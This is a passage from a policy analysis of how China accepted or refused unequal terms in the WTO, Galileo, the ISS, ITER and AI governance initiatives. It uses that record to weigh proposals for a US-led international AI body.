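Zhu lost influence largely because the deal failed, so his loss is weak evidence that the memory of humiliation constrains policy. Fewsmith thinks Zhu would have returned to applause, some of it feigned, if Clinton had accepted the deal. The Heritage Foundation commentary *Information Ministry Chief's Resignation is a Letter to Bill Clinton* (1999) likewise blamed Clinton's "bait-and-switch tactics" for the loss of face in Beijing. Li Peng reportedly criticized Zhu's conduct and the pace of his reforms, but not the decision to join the WTO. The language of 1915 gave Zhu's rivals, and ministries protecting their industries, a powerful way to attack him, and it probably delayed an agreement but did not prevent one.

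### The November agreement and the value of a title

Clinton soon regretted his refusal and telephoned Jiang twice in the autumn to revive the talks. After six days of bargaining in Beijing, the two governments signed on November 15, 1999. Fewsmith judged the terms roughly as strong as those of April, but China had held firm on some points. In remarks published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, Zhu had said foreigners could buy into Chinese telecommunications companies as long as China kept a controlling share. The list on the USTR's website allowed foreigners to own up to 51 percent, but the final agreement, by Lai's account, allowed 49 to 50 percent. The United States also gave up its demand to keep textile quotas until 2010 and accepted a safeguard instead.

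The talks nearly deadlocked in their first two days over whether China would join as a developing country. The United States accepted this on November 12, but China still agreed to end export subsidies on entry, gave up transition periods open to other developing countries, and accepted a lower ceiling on farm support. China had risked the talks for a title after conceding many of its usual privileges. This is some evidence that China values rank apart from material interest, though the title could also help it claim easier terms in later negotiations.

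China's leaders had told the media to avoid sensational coverage of the agreement, which also left its opponents with few places to speak. Days after the signing, a telephone poll of 1,156 people found 98.9 percent agreeing that entry was in China's interest. Lai wonders how much of this was excitement that the media had stirred up, but the result hardly suggests that the public saw the deal as a new unequal treaty. Even so, according to China-US Focus, the government held no official celebrations when China entered in 2001, because membership remained so controversial.

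### Why the leaders signed

Most of the special terms left China no worse off than it had been outside the WTO. By the end of 1998, 23 countries had opened 327 dumping cases against Chinese exports, and they could use tougher methods against China because it was not a member. Section 15 let them keep using those methods, but for the first time gave China a date when the main provision would expire. Textile exporters, who brought in almost a quarter of China's export earnings, already faced quotas.

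Membership also freed China from a yearly review in Washington. Each year the president had to renew China's normal trade status, and Congress could vote to overturn the renewal, which led to debates over human rights and the trade deficit. WTO rules required the United States to make that status permanent if it wanted the benefits of China's entry, and Congress did so in 2000. China's trade access then had legal protection instead of depending on a yearly American decision. OpenAI's proposals for an AI body contain no comparable protection against a cutoff like the one Washington imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

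The expected gains from joining were large. Chinese exports had hardly grown in the first nine months of 1999, and foreign investment was falling. Lai cites forecasts that China's total trade would rise from $320 billion in 1998 to $600 billion in 2005. It reached about $1.4 trillion. China also had reasons to join soon. Zhu reportedly told Jiang that China would have to concede much more if it could not join within a year, and the WTO was about to begin talks on new rules that China wanted to help write. Beijing also did not want Taiwan to enter first.

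Zhu at first worried that foreign competition would be too much for state-owned companies already undergoing reform. When managers and officials resisted his reforms, he came to see outside pressure as useful. Cao Jianming, an economic and legal adviser, told the leadership that protection only prolonged inefficiency. He pointed to Chinese television makers, which had lost most of their home market to foreign brands and then won it back. The legal scholar Karen Halverson argues that accession made the reforms irrevocable. Some terms that looked like foreign impositions therefore helped the reformers who accepted them. An AI body might find similar allies in Beijing if officials wanted stricter controls on Chinese developers than they could impose on their own.

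Time limits also made the more visible terms easier to accept, because a country expecting to grow could put up with unequal treatment for a while. But China's leaders also accepted permanent inequality in some technical rules, including the farm-subsidy ceiling and the rules that let other countries use foreign benchmarks when measuring Chinese subsidies.

### Tires and the fifteenth year

President George W. Bush refused every request that reached him to use the product safeguard. In September 2009, President Barack Obama granted one from the United Steelworkers union and put an extra duty on Chinese car and light-truck tires, starting at 35 percent and falling to 25 percent in the third year. Chinese officials condemned the duty as protectionism and opened dumping investigations into American cars and chicken. China also challenged the duty at the WTO, but lost both the case and the appeal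 because it had agreed to the safeguard. The tire duties ended in 2012, and the safeguard expired on schedule in 2013. Up to that point, the time limits had worked as China expected.

The terms for ending section 15 were much less clear. Subparagraph (a)(ii) lets an importing country ignore Chinese prices if the producers cannot show that their industry operates under market conditions. Under subparagraph (d), this provision "shall expire 15 years after the date of accession", which was December 11, 2016. China concluded that countries would have to use Chinese prices from then on, and the day after the deadline it began WTO cases against the United States and the European Union.

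The other side pointed out that only (a)(ii) had expired. The opening words of section 15(a) still mention methods "not based on a strict comparison with domestic prices", and all of subparagraph (a) ends only when China proves under the importing country's law that it is a market economy. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession*, an article in a trade law journal, argues that the text does not promise automatic market-economy status in 2016. That is correct, but it does not settle the narrower question of which prices investigators may use. If they can continue exactly as before, the expiry of (a)(ii) has almost no effect, and it is hard to see why China would have bargained for it. But if they must change their methods, it is unclear why the negotiators left the rest of (a) in force.

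No WTO ruling has resolved this. In 2017 the US Commerce Department reaffirmed that China was a nonmarket economy, and the European Union replaced its old method with one that allows outside prices for any country whose economy the state significantly distorts. China took only the European case to a panel, then asked the panel to stop work in 2019, after press reports that China was going to lose. The case lapsed a year later.

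### What Washington and Beijing learned

American officials had expected the terms of entry to change China. In *How the WTO Changed China*, Tan recalls their hope of keeping the country on a path toward free markets and quotes Clinton's argument that membership would "commit China to play by the rules". In January 2018, the Trump administration told Congress that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry on terms that had failed to secure an open, market-oriented economy. President Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai, reached much the same conclusion in a statement released by USTR (2025), saying that China still took a "state-directed, non-market approach" after 23 years of membership.

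China's record of compliance is mixed. In 2014 the WTO's highest court ruled against China's taxes and quotas on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. Most members may tax their exports, but China had promised to give up nearly all such taxes, and the judges did not let it invoke the usual exception for protecting health and the environment. China removed the measures the next year. In 2019 a WTO panel found that China had exceeded its 8.5 percent ceiling on support for wheat and rice. American officials also accuse China of evading the rules by informally pressuring foreign companies to share technology.

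Even so, a USTR report described by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg attributes the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led system and only a small part to breaches of WTO rules. If that is right, the main problem was the agreement's scope, because China could keep many of its specific promises and still develop an economy very different from the one Washington had expected. American negotiators who draw this lesson would want an AI body to limit what Chinese laboratories build, and would rely less on membership to change Beijing's aims.

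The United States meanwhile weakened the court meant to hold both countries to their promises. Successive administrations complained that the WTO's Appellate Body was exceeding its authority, and from 2017 Washington blocked all new appointments to it. Since December 11, 2019, it has had too few judges to hear new appeals. A government that loses a case can now prevent a binding result by filing an appeal, because the appeal cannot be heard. The United States did this in 2020 after a panel ruled against its tariffs on Chinese goods. China joined the European Union and others in a substitute appeals system. When China won another case in January 2026, over American tax credits for clean energy, USTR (2026) responded that "existing WTO rules are inadequate" to deal with Chinese overcapacity.

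The US and Chinese governments now each publish reports on the other's failures. A US law from 2000 still requires a yearly report on China (USTR, 2026). In a 2025 report, the Chinese government urged the United States to follow WTO rules and drop its "reciprocal tariffs", according to China Daily.

In September 2025, China gave up part of what it had fought for in 1999. Premier Li Qiang announced in New York that China would seek no new special treatment for developing countries in current or future WTO negotiations. Fortune (2025) noted that this removed an obstacle to agreement with the United States on reforming the organization. But as in 1999, Beijing was more willing to give up benefits than its developing-country status. *China won't seek special treatment in WTO pacts* (2025), a report from the Chinese trade promotion agency CCPIT, quotes a vice minister's assurance that China would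 keep that status. China also kept the privileges it already had.

The evidence is mostly public statements and lawsuits, so it is harder to tell what Chinese leaders privately concluded. They have good reason to regard entry as a success, since China became the world's largest exporter within eight years, but also to distrust a time limit that the other side can interpret for itself or a court that one member can shut down. Forethought's promise of a definitive treaty is weaker than the expiry clause China obtained in 2001, because the promise includes neither a dated end to China's lower rank nor an independent court to enforce one.

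## Galileo, the International Space Station and ITER

China joined the WTO on harsh terms, but other members could not simply cancel the rights it gained. Its place in Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, was much less secure. China joined as a paying junior partner in 2003 and lost its seat at the end of 2006, when the Europeans closed the body it had joined. The partners in the International Space Station (ISS) never admitted China, but the members building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, gave it the same share as the United States, Russia and Japan. China pursued its own program in all three fields. The dates of its decisions mostly contradict the common claim that exclusion drove it to do so.

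### A stake in Galileo

Europe relied on the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military runs. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (Matias, 2007) traces Europe's wish for an alternative partly to the Kosovo war, when European forces depended entirely on the American system. The European Union invited other countries to contribute to Galileo, and on October 30, 2003, it signed a cooperation agreement with China. Europe hoped for sales in the Chinese market, and China wanted advanced technology and a share of the expected revenue.

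Galileo would have several civilian signals and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for European governments and their security forces. The Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003) did not give China the encrypted signal. The two sides would need a separate agreement to extend cooperation to that service, the system's security features or its critical controls. China also accepted a one-sided rule on exports. If Galileo's security authority recommended that European governments license exports of a sensitive item, China would need the authority's permission to sell that item to a third country. Either side could end the agreement on three months' notice. The two sides were to settle disputes over it through "friendly consultations", though either could still use the WTO's dispute procedures.

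China pledged €200 million to Galileo, nearly 6 percent of the project's estimated cost of €3.5 billion. (Matias gives €230 million, but the European documents agree on the lower figure.) According to the Belgian Council of Ministers' *Civiel globaal satellietnavigatiesysteem* (2007), China had paid €5 million of this to the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the Brussels body that managed the development phase. Another €65 million was for work by Chinese industry, and €130 million was for later phases, in cash or in kind. China joined the Joint Undertaking in October 2004 and sent three experts to its office the following April, according to a press release in Times Higher Education. Chinese companies began work on ground equipment, receivers and a search-and-rescue payload for the first satellites.

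China's financial risk was therefore small. The trade paper SpaceNews reported in June 2006 that almost all the money would be spent in China, and that the Europeans would probably refund the €5 million after deducting expenses. By then it was clear that China would lose its place before most of the €130 million was due.

### How China lost its seat

For a time, China could expect its position in Galileo to improve. In July 2005 the European transport commissioner, Jacques Barrot, said that China should remain part of the project, according to AFP's *China Urged To Take Full Part In Europe's Galileo Space Project* (2005). At a summit that year, the EU and China discussed China's entry into the Supervisory Authority, the public body that would own Galileo once the Joint Undertaking closed.

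European transport ministers met on June 9, 2006, and an official told SpaceNews that they agreed at least that China could not join the new authority, which would oversee the encrypted service Beijing had asked to use. China's stake was in the Joint Undertaking, and a SpaceNews editorial pointed out that nothing made that deal binding on the successor. The Europeans let China's membership end with the Joint Undertaking, so they did not have to expel it.

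The 2003 agreement could not help, because it was not yet in force. On January 26, 2007, almost four weeks after the Joint Undertaking was due to close, Belgium's cabinet approved a draft law to ratify the agreement. It noted that the two sides had still not settled how China might join the new authority. In July 2008 Europe published procurement rules that gave China no right to bid for Galileo contracts, because it had not signed the WTO's separate agreement on government purchasing. SpaceNews reported that this made it almost impossible for China to contribute to the satellites, including the search-and-rescue payload it had hoped to supply for the full system.

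It is harder to say how much Washington contributed to this. The United States had opposed Galileo itself, and in 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to NATO members that the system could interfere with American military operations. After the deal with China, American officials and analysts warned that Europe was helping to modernize the Chinese army, which might use Galileo in a war over Taiwan. European officials repeatedly answered that China would never get the encrypted signal, so they could hardly give China a seat on the body that ran it.

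But the Europeans also had their own reasons to exclude China. They had always intended the encrypted service for European governments, and some feared that Chinese companies would take the manufacturing jobs expected from Galileo. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* also cites the collapse of the plan to finance Galileo partly with private money as a cause. American pressure probably made exclusion more likely, but the ministers might well have reached the same decision without it.

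### BeiDou and the shared frequencies

As China was losing its seat in the Galileo project, it announced that it would expand its regional navigation system, BeiDou, into a global one called Compass. It planned to put the encrypted Compass signal on frequencies that overlapped with those of Galileo's encrypted service, and possibly with those of the GPS military code.

In peacetime, signals can share frequencies without disturbing each other, so the plan broke no international rule. In a war, however, an army wants to jam every navigation signal in the area except its own encrypted one. Europe can jam a Chinese signal on separate frequencies and keep its own, but if the frequencies overlap, jamming one signal jams both. France had earlier wanted Galileo to share frequencies with the GPS military code. The United States objected, and in 2004 Europe agreed to keep the two signals' frequencies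 separate.

European officials speculated that China was using the overlap to bargain for the encrypted service. The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) quotes Eric Hagt, an analyst at the World Security Institute in Washington, wondering whether the overlap was "payback for being booted out of Galileo". SpaceNews reported a European Commission estimate that redesigning Galileo to avoid the overlap could cost more than the €200 million China had pledged. In March 2009, SpaceNews also reported, a Chinese official conceded that two years of talks had made "no concrete progress", partly because China's engineers had been too busy building Compass. The two sides were still arranging meetings about the overlap in September 2012.

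Hagt thought that Europe's treatment of China "really moved the Chinese schedule ahead". He may be right about the pace, but the program began earlier. China declared an independent navigation system a priority in 2000 and launched its first two BeiDou satellites that year. The preamble to the 2003 agreement recognizes the "advanced state" of BeiDou. Yin Jun, of the Chinese science ministry, told a conference that China had applied for its frequencies at about the same time as Europe, according to SpaceNews. To keep their claims, each had to launch a satellite into medium orbit, Europe by June 2006 and China by a deadline in 2007. Since countries generally have about seven years to do this, China probably applied around 2000, well before it joined Galileo. The deadline explains the April 2007 launch at least as well as China's exclusion does.

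Chinese officials told the Europeans that Galileo was for commerce, while China's own system, BeiDou (also called Compass), was a strategic interest. On that view, even access to Galileo's encrypted signal would not have replaced BeiDou, because Europe could still have switched it off. Europe itself was building Galileo even though its American ally offered GPS for free. Shen Dingli, a security expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Christian Science Monitor that China felt "that we were not treated equally" but also had "no big need to join Galileo".

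China lost little money and no essential technology when it lost its seat in Galileo, which is perhaps why it could shrug off the loss. Its own navigation system, BeiDou, has offered a worldwide service since 2020. The exclusion seems to have done more damage to cooperation in general. At a meeting some years later, Gongling Sun, who represented a state-owned Chinese space company in Europe, said "we were invited, and then we were uninvited". Hartwig Bischoff, a European Commission official, acknowledged at the same meeting that the exclusion had reduced Chinese participation in EU research programs across the board.

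China still accepted junior membership in Galileo. Beijing signed an agreement that withheld the encrypted service, put its exports under a European authority and did not promise it a role in running the finished system. It presumably hoped for better terms later, as it did in the IMF, but its position in Galileo got worse.

### What China asked of the space station partners

NASA, the American space agency, also has the lead role in managing the International Space Station. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed the station's governing agreement in 1998. The partners try to decide by consensus, but NASA can settle many operating questions when they cannot agree. Outside the Russian part of the station, NASA is entitled to 76.6 percent of the research capacity, Japan to 12.8 percent, Europe to 8.3 percent and Canada to 2.3 percent. If China had joined,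 it would have been a junior partner.

In October 2007 Li Xueyong, a vice minister of science and technology, told reporters that China hoped to become the seventeenth partner in the International Space Station, counting the sixteen countries already involved. Other Chinese officials expressed similar interest. But there is no public record of a formal application, or of a decision by the partners to reject one. To say that the United States "banned" China from the station therefore oversimplifies what happened. Washington made it clear that an application would fail, and Beijing did not submit one.

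If China had formally applied to join the International Space Station, its admission would have required an amendment to the 1998 agreement. Every existing partner must accept an amendment, so the United States could have blocked China on its own. Jean-Jacques Dordain, the head of the European Space Agency, publicly favored bringing in more countries, including China, but could not do so without US consent.

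American objections went back to the 1990s. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing nuclear weapons secrets and American satellite companies of helping to improve Chinese rockets. China's military ran its astronaut program, so anything China learned about docking or life support might reach the armed forces. In January 2007, nine months before Li's remark, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. Some members of Congress also objected to working with a government that imprisoned dissidents and religious believers.

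Li's remark is weak evidence that Beijing would have accepted the terms, because he didn't say what China would concede for a place, and expressing interest commits a government to almost nothing. The remark does suggest that American leadership of a project did not by itself keep China from seeking a place, even in a field that the Party treats as a source of national pride.

### The Wolf Amendment

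Washington briefly moved toward cooperation. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed in November 2009 to start a dialogue on human spaceflight, and NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, visited China the next October. In January 2011, Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican and longtime critic of China's human rights record, became chair of the House subcommittee that funded NASA. Congress put his restriction into a spending law that April.

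The Wolf Amendment bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on a "bilateral policy, program, order, or contract of any kind" with China or a Chinese-owned company, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. The original clause also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Congress has renewed the restriction in later spending laws.

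The amendment does not mention the space station or forbid multilateral projects. But each partner agency in the station has its own memorandum with NASA, and NASA could not negotiate one with China without an exception. The law therefore blocked Chinese membership, which had already been unlikely.

The limits of the Wolf Amendment have caused confusion even inside NASA. In 2013 the organizers of a conference on planets around other stars, held at a NASA center in California, turned away Chinese scientists. Wolf himself objected that the law covered only bilateral activities, and NASA reversed the decision. Later versions of the clause let NASA work with China if it first consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no official responsible for human rights abuses. NASA did this in 2019 to observe the landing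 site of a Chinese lunar probe, and in 2023 to let scientists it funds apply to study Chinese lunar soil samples.

Other parts of the US government are free to cooperate with China. In May 2014 the State Department and China's satellite navigation office set up a dialogue on making the civilian signals of GPS and BeiDou work together, and after three years they reached joint conclusions. The current Wolf Amendment would not cover an AI body that ran through the Commerce Department, but Congress could attach a similar clause to CAISI's budget whatever the White House had promised Beijing.

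Congress shows little sign of dropping the restriction. Payload reported a debate on repeal nearly 15 years after the amendment became law. A bill in the 2025–2026 Congress, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*, would extend the restriction to the National Space Council, which coordinates American space policy, and keep exceptions narrow.

### Tiangong before and after exclusion

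China's space station, Tiangong, has been complete since late 2022. It has three main modules, normally houses three astronauts and is much smaller than the ISS. People often cite it as proof that the Wolf Amendment backfired.

The Chinese leadership approved its human spaceflight program on September 21, 1992. The program had three stages: spacecraft that could carry people, then spacewalks, docking and a small laboratory, and finally a permanent station. Russia had not yet joined the American station project, and the agreement that governs the ISS was signed more than five years later. In September 2010 the Chinese government approved the detailed plan for the final stage, with completion due around 2020. Wolf's clause became law seven months later. If exclusion had sped up the work, China should have finished early. It finished about two years late, mainly because its heavy rocket failed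 in 2017.

Exclusion from the ISS could still have influenced China's decision. As an ISS partner, China would have had research time and somewhere to send its astronauts, so the finance ministry might have questioned the need for a Chinese station, and the leaders might have postponed the third stage or made it smaller. American hostility was already known before 2011, so a test of the effect of exclusion should start earlier than the Wolf Amendment. Minutes of the 2010 decision would show whether officials still hoped for a place on the ISS. Without them, the safest reading is that exclusion strengthened the argument for a plan China already had and ensured that China would run the station alone.

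Tiangong did give Beijing something to offer other countries. In 2019 China and the UN's space office selected nine experiments for the station, involving institutions from 17 countries. In February 2025 China agreed to train Pakistani astronauts and take one to Tiangong. European astronauts had trained with Chinese crews in 2017, but the European Space Agency said in 2023 that it had neither the money nor the political approval to send people to a second station. The two agencies' heads met in Paris in January 2026, for the first time since 2017. According to China in Space's *European, Chinese Space Agency Heads Meet for First Time Since 2017* (2026), they discussed joint science missions, including one soon to launch. The ISS is due to retire in the early 2030s, and unless commercial stations replace it in time, Tiangong could be the only place in orbit for countries to send astronauts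 for long stays.

### Two plans for the Moon

Countries have split into two groups over lunar exploration. The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020. The accords are nonbinding principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies, including the release of scientific data, help in emergencies, and "safety zones" in which countries avoid interfering with each other's work. Any state may sign, and more than sixty had done so by 2026. Signatories get seats on spacecraft only through separate agreements with NASA, such as the one that put a Canadian, Jeremy Hansen, on the Artemis II flight around the Moon in April 2026.

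China and Russia agreed in March 2021 to build the International Lunar Research Station near the Moon's south pole. By 2025 China counted 17 countries and international organizations as participants, including Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. The plan calls for a basic station by about 2035. China separately intends to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. Countries can join both the Chinese-led project and the US-led Artemis Accords, as Thailand and Senegal have.

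China could legally sign the accords, but it would be endorsing principles that Washington had drafted with a few allies, and it would get little in return as long as the Wolf Amendment keeps NASA from flying with it. In 2020, a Chinese military commentator quoted in the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, compared the American plans to the enclosure of common land and to colonization. The language recalls the unequal treaties, but China also has a material interest in staying out.

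The lunar station is a better example than Tiangong of what exclusion can cause. China's robotic lunar program dates from 2004 and needed no American push, but a joint station under a separate charter, with other governments recruited as members, makes most sense for a country that cannot join the American one. Russia had its own motives, since it had lost interest in a minor role in NASA's lunar plans before it signed with China. China has put itself at the center of the project, as it did in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It and Russia proposed the station and settled the main elements of the plan before inviting others to join.

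### An equal share of ITER

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. China entered the negotiations in early 2003, before the partners had chosen a site, and signed the founding agreement in November 2006 with the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe, as host, took on about 45 percent of the construction cost, and the other six members took on about 9 percent each.

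Every member sits on the ITER Council, which must be unanimous to admit new members and to make several other major decisions. On most other questions the members seek consensus, and if that fails they vote with weights that reflect their contributions. If the weights matched the cost shares exactly, Europe would have 45 percent of the vote, and the other six members together could outvote it. Under Forethought's plan, by contrast, the United States could outvote all the others combined on ordinary decisions.

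China pays for one eleventh of the ITER reactor but can use the results of the whole project in its own research. Each member must license the intellectual property it creates for ITER to all the others, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, members can get licenses on terms no worse than those offered to outsiders. Members contribute mostly components rather than cash, so Chinese institutes and factories gained experience making superconducting cable, magnet supports and parts of the reactor's inner wall.

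These terms made Europe's larger role easy for China to accept. China had no site in the running and backed the French one against Japan's. Europe would get the construction jobs and the prestige, but it paid five times as much as China. No other member ranked above China, including the United States, which had left the project in the late 1990s and returned to the talks at about the time China entered. India joined the negotiations in December 2005, after the site was chosen, and still received the same share as every member except Europe.

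The ITER agreement also protected the members against Europe, the host. It was to run for 35 years, and after ten years any member except Europe could withdraw. Europe could not leave and keep the building, or replace the organization with a Europe-only successor, as it did in Galileo at almost exactly the same time. Europe thus offered China a secure place in ITER but a precarious one in Galileo. Galileo had an encrypted signal for soldiers and police. ITER has nothing comparable, and fusion may not produce commercial power for decades.

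China has kept building its own fusion machines as a full member of ITER. Its EAST reactor in Hefei produced its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, two months before China signed the ITER agreement. China is building a larger reactor, BEST, in the same city and is due to finish it in 2027. ITER's members have meanwhile pushed back the end of assembly from 2025 to 2035 and the end of the whole project from 2042 to 2059, according to EU auditors cited by Science|Business. These delays give China another reason to work alone, but it was already doing so when it joined.

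## How China has answered AI invitations since 2023

In Galileo and ITER, China had to commit money and industry for years. The governments that have invited it to cooperate on AI have asked for much less, usually a signature on a nonbinding statement. Since 2023 China has signed most of the statements on civilian AI and declined most of those on military AI. Nobody has yet offered it junior membership in an AI body with real powers, so these answers are only indirect evidence of how it would respond to such an offer. China's talks with the United States in 2026 are more direct evidence, because they took place while Washington was tightening its controls on chips.

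The table lists the main multilateral invitations in order, with the American answers for comparison.

| Date | Invitation | Led by | What it asked | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 2023 | Military AI summit, The Hague | Netherlands, South Korea | Endorse a general call for responsible use | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Feb. 2023, revised Nov. | Declaration on military AI | United States | Adopt voluntary safeguards | Did not endorse | Author |
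| Nov. 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Britain | Recognize frontier risks and cooperate on research | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | United States | Support common principles for civilian AI | Co-sponsored | Author |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement, Seoul AI summit | South Korea, Britain | Work toward shared thresholds for severe risks | Did not sign | Signed |
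| July 2024 | UN resolution on building AI capacity | China | Help poorer countries develop and use AI | Author | Co-sponsored |
| Sept. 2024 | Military AI summit, Seoul | South Korea | Endorse a more detailed blueprint | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Nov. 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | United States | Coordinate testing and research | Not a member | Founding member |
| Feb. 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit | France, India | Support inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Refused |
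| Aug. 2025 | UN scientific panel and dialogue | UN General Assembly | Share evidence and discuss governance | Supported | Later opposed the panel's appointment |
| Feb. 2026 | Military AI summit, A Coruña | Spain | Endorse a set of principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Feb. 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | Support wide access to trustworthy AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### Statements on civilian AI

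Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and invited China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the invitation as a strategic decision that caused considerable controversy. China signed the summit's declaration along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they took on no obligations.

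On the second day, Britain held a smaller meeting, without China, for governments it considered like-minded. They discussed testing new models with the leading companies. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said in advance that some sessions might not be suitable for China, so Beijing presumably signed the declaration knowing that it would miss the practical part. This is slight evidence that China will accept second-tier treatment when it loses little by doing so and is treated the same as everyone else in the public document.

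The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, suggests the opposite. China took no part in the leaders' session, and it sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement. A Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, joined fifteen other companies in making voluntary safety commitments there. Beijing may have resented its lesser role, but it may also have objected to the statement itself, which went further than the Bletchley declaration by anticipating thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be too severe without safeguards.

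China and the United States have supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN. The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. China proposed a resolution on helping developing countries with AI that July, and the United States co-sponsored it. The assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military uses, which made them easy to support. Still, China was willing to co-sponsor a resolution drafted by the United States, as long as the forum gave every state the same vote.

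At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement with about sixty other countries, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration that more than eighty countries supported.

### Military AI

China has been much more cautious about statements on military AI. In February 2023 it endorsed the call to action from the summit in The Hague, a general appeal to governments to use military AI responsibly. The United States presented its own declaration at the same summit, asking states to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems properly, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Any country could endorse the declaration, and more than fifty have, but China has not.

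These two texts can be compared unusually closely because they came out at the same place within days of each other. China may have endorsed only one of them because the other was American. But the American text was also more specific, and a government that endorses specific safeguards can expect to be asked whether its armed forces follow them.

China also declined to endorse the blueprint that about sixty countries supported at the second military AI summit, in Seoul in September 2024. The blueprint called for, among other things, human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control those decisions, and both governments published the commitment. China thus agreed with one equal partner to a principle it had declined to endorse as part of a multilateral document. Here too, China accepted the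 narrower text, since the Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons while the blueprint covered military AI as a whole.

China has not always supported AI proposals at the UN either. In November 2023, a General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution asking the secretary-general to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favor, and China was one of eight countries that abstained. At the third summit on military AI, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and both China and the United States declined.

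### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members collect evidence, and its chairs chose not to make policy recommendations. China was among the 117 states that voted to appoint the members in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against.

The dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN members, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States took part only at the working level and sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China had chosen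 capacity as the subject of its own resolution two years earlier, so the UN's agenda suits China well.

UN rules also suit China. According to the panel's first report, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. If an AI body allocated votes by computing power, the United States could pass even decisions that required a two-thirds majority, and China would have less than half the votes needed to block them. In the General Assembly, each country has one vote. China would therefore have reason to prefer the UN even if it had never experienced the unequal treaties. It also gives up little by taking part in the UN panel and dialogue, because neither can impose limits on anyone.

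### Why China formed CnAISDA

The network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing that exists to the US-led body OpenAI has proposed. Its founding members, nine countries and the European Union, met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among them. It had no national institute at the time, so even a host that wanted to include China would have had to decide which Chinese organization to invite.

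Three months later, at a side event of the Paris summit, China announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its representatives presented as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and uses "research network" instead of "association". The Chinese term is more accurate, because CnAISDA links existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry.

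Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of well-connected experts who had worried about catastrophic risks for years. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science; Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The British and American institutes, both announced at Bletchley, gave this group a model and a reason to want official partners abroad. In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Several organizations in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and making the institute a network allowed the government to avoid choosing among them.

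The experts appear sincerely concerned about safety, but the government probably backed CnAISDA largely to gain a part in international discussions. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study, think so, and the association's design fits this explanation. It can meet foreign institutes, speak for China at conferences and advise the government. As of mid-2025 it did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and it had no visible power over Chinese developers. Its leaders credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

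CnAISDA could therefore join a US-led body quickly but promise very little. It could discuss test methods or the definition of an incident, but it could not order a Chinese company to stop a training run or let inspectors into a data center. The Chinese government would have to make those promises. The American center, CAISI, is also limited because its agreements with developers to test their models are voluntary.

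The association also suggests that China is willing to discuss AI outside the UN. Beijing set up a body that resembled the Western institutes and introduced it at a summit outside the UN system. It would have had little need for such a body if it wanted nothing to do with such networks. CnAISDA's members also use UN meetings. At a UN telecommunications summit in July 2026, one member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organizations worldwide to pool their resources for testing models.

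### From Beijing to Washington

The American and Chinese governments held only one official meeting on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. Each side complained about the other's conduct, and China called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance.

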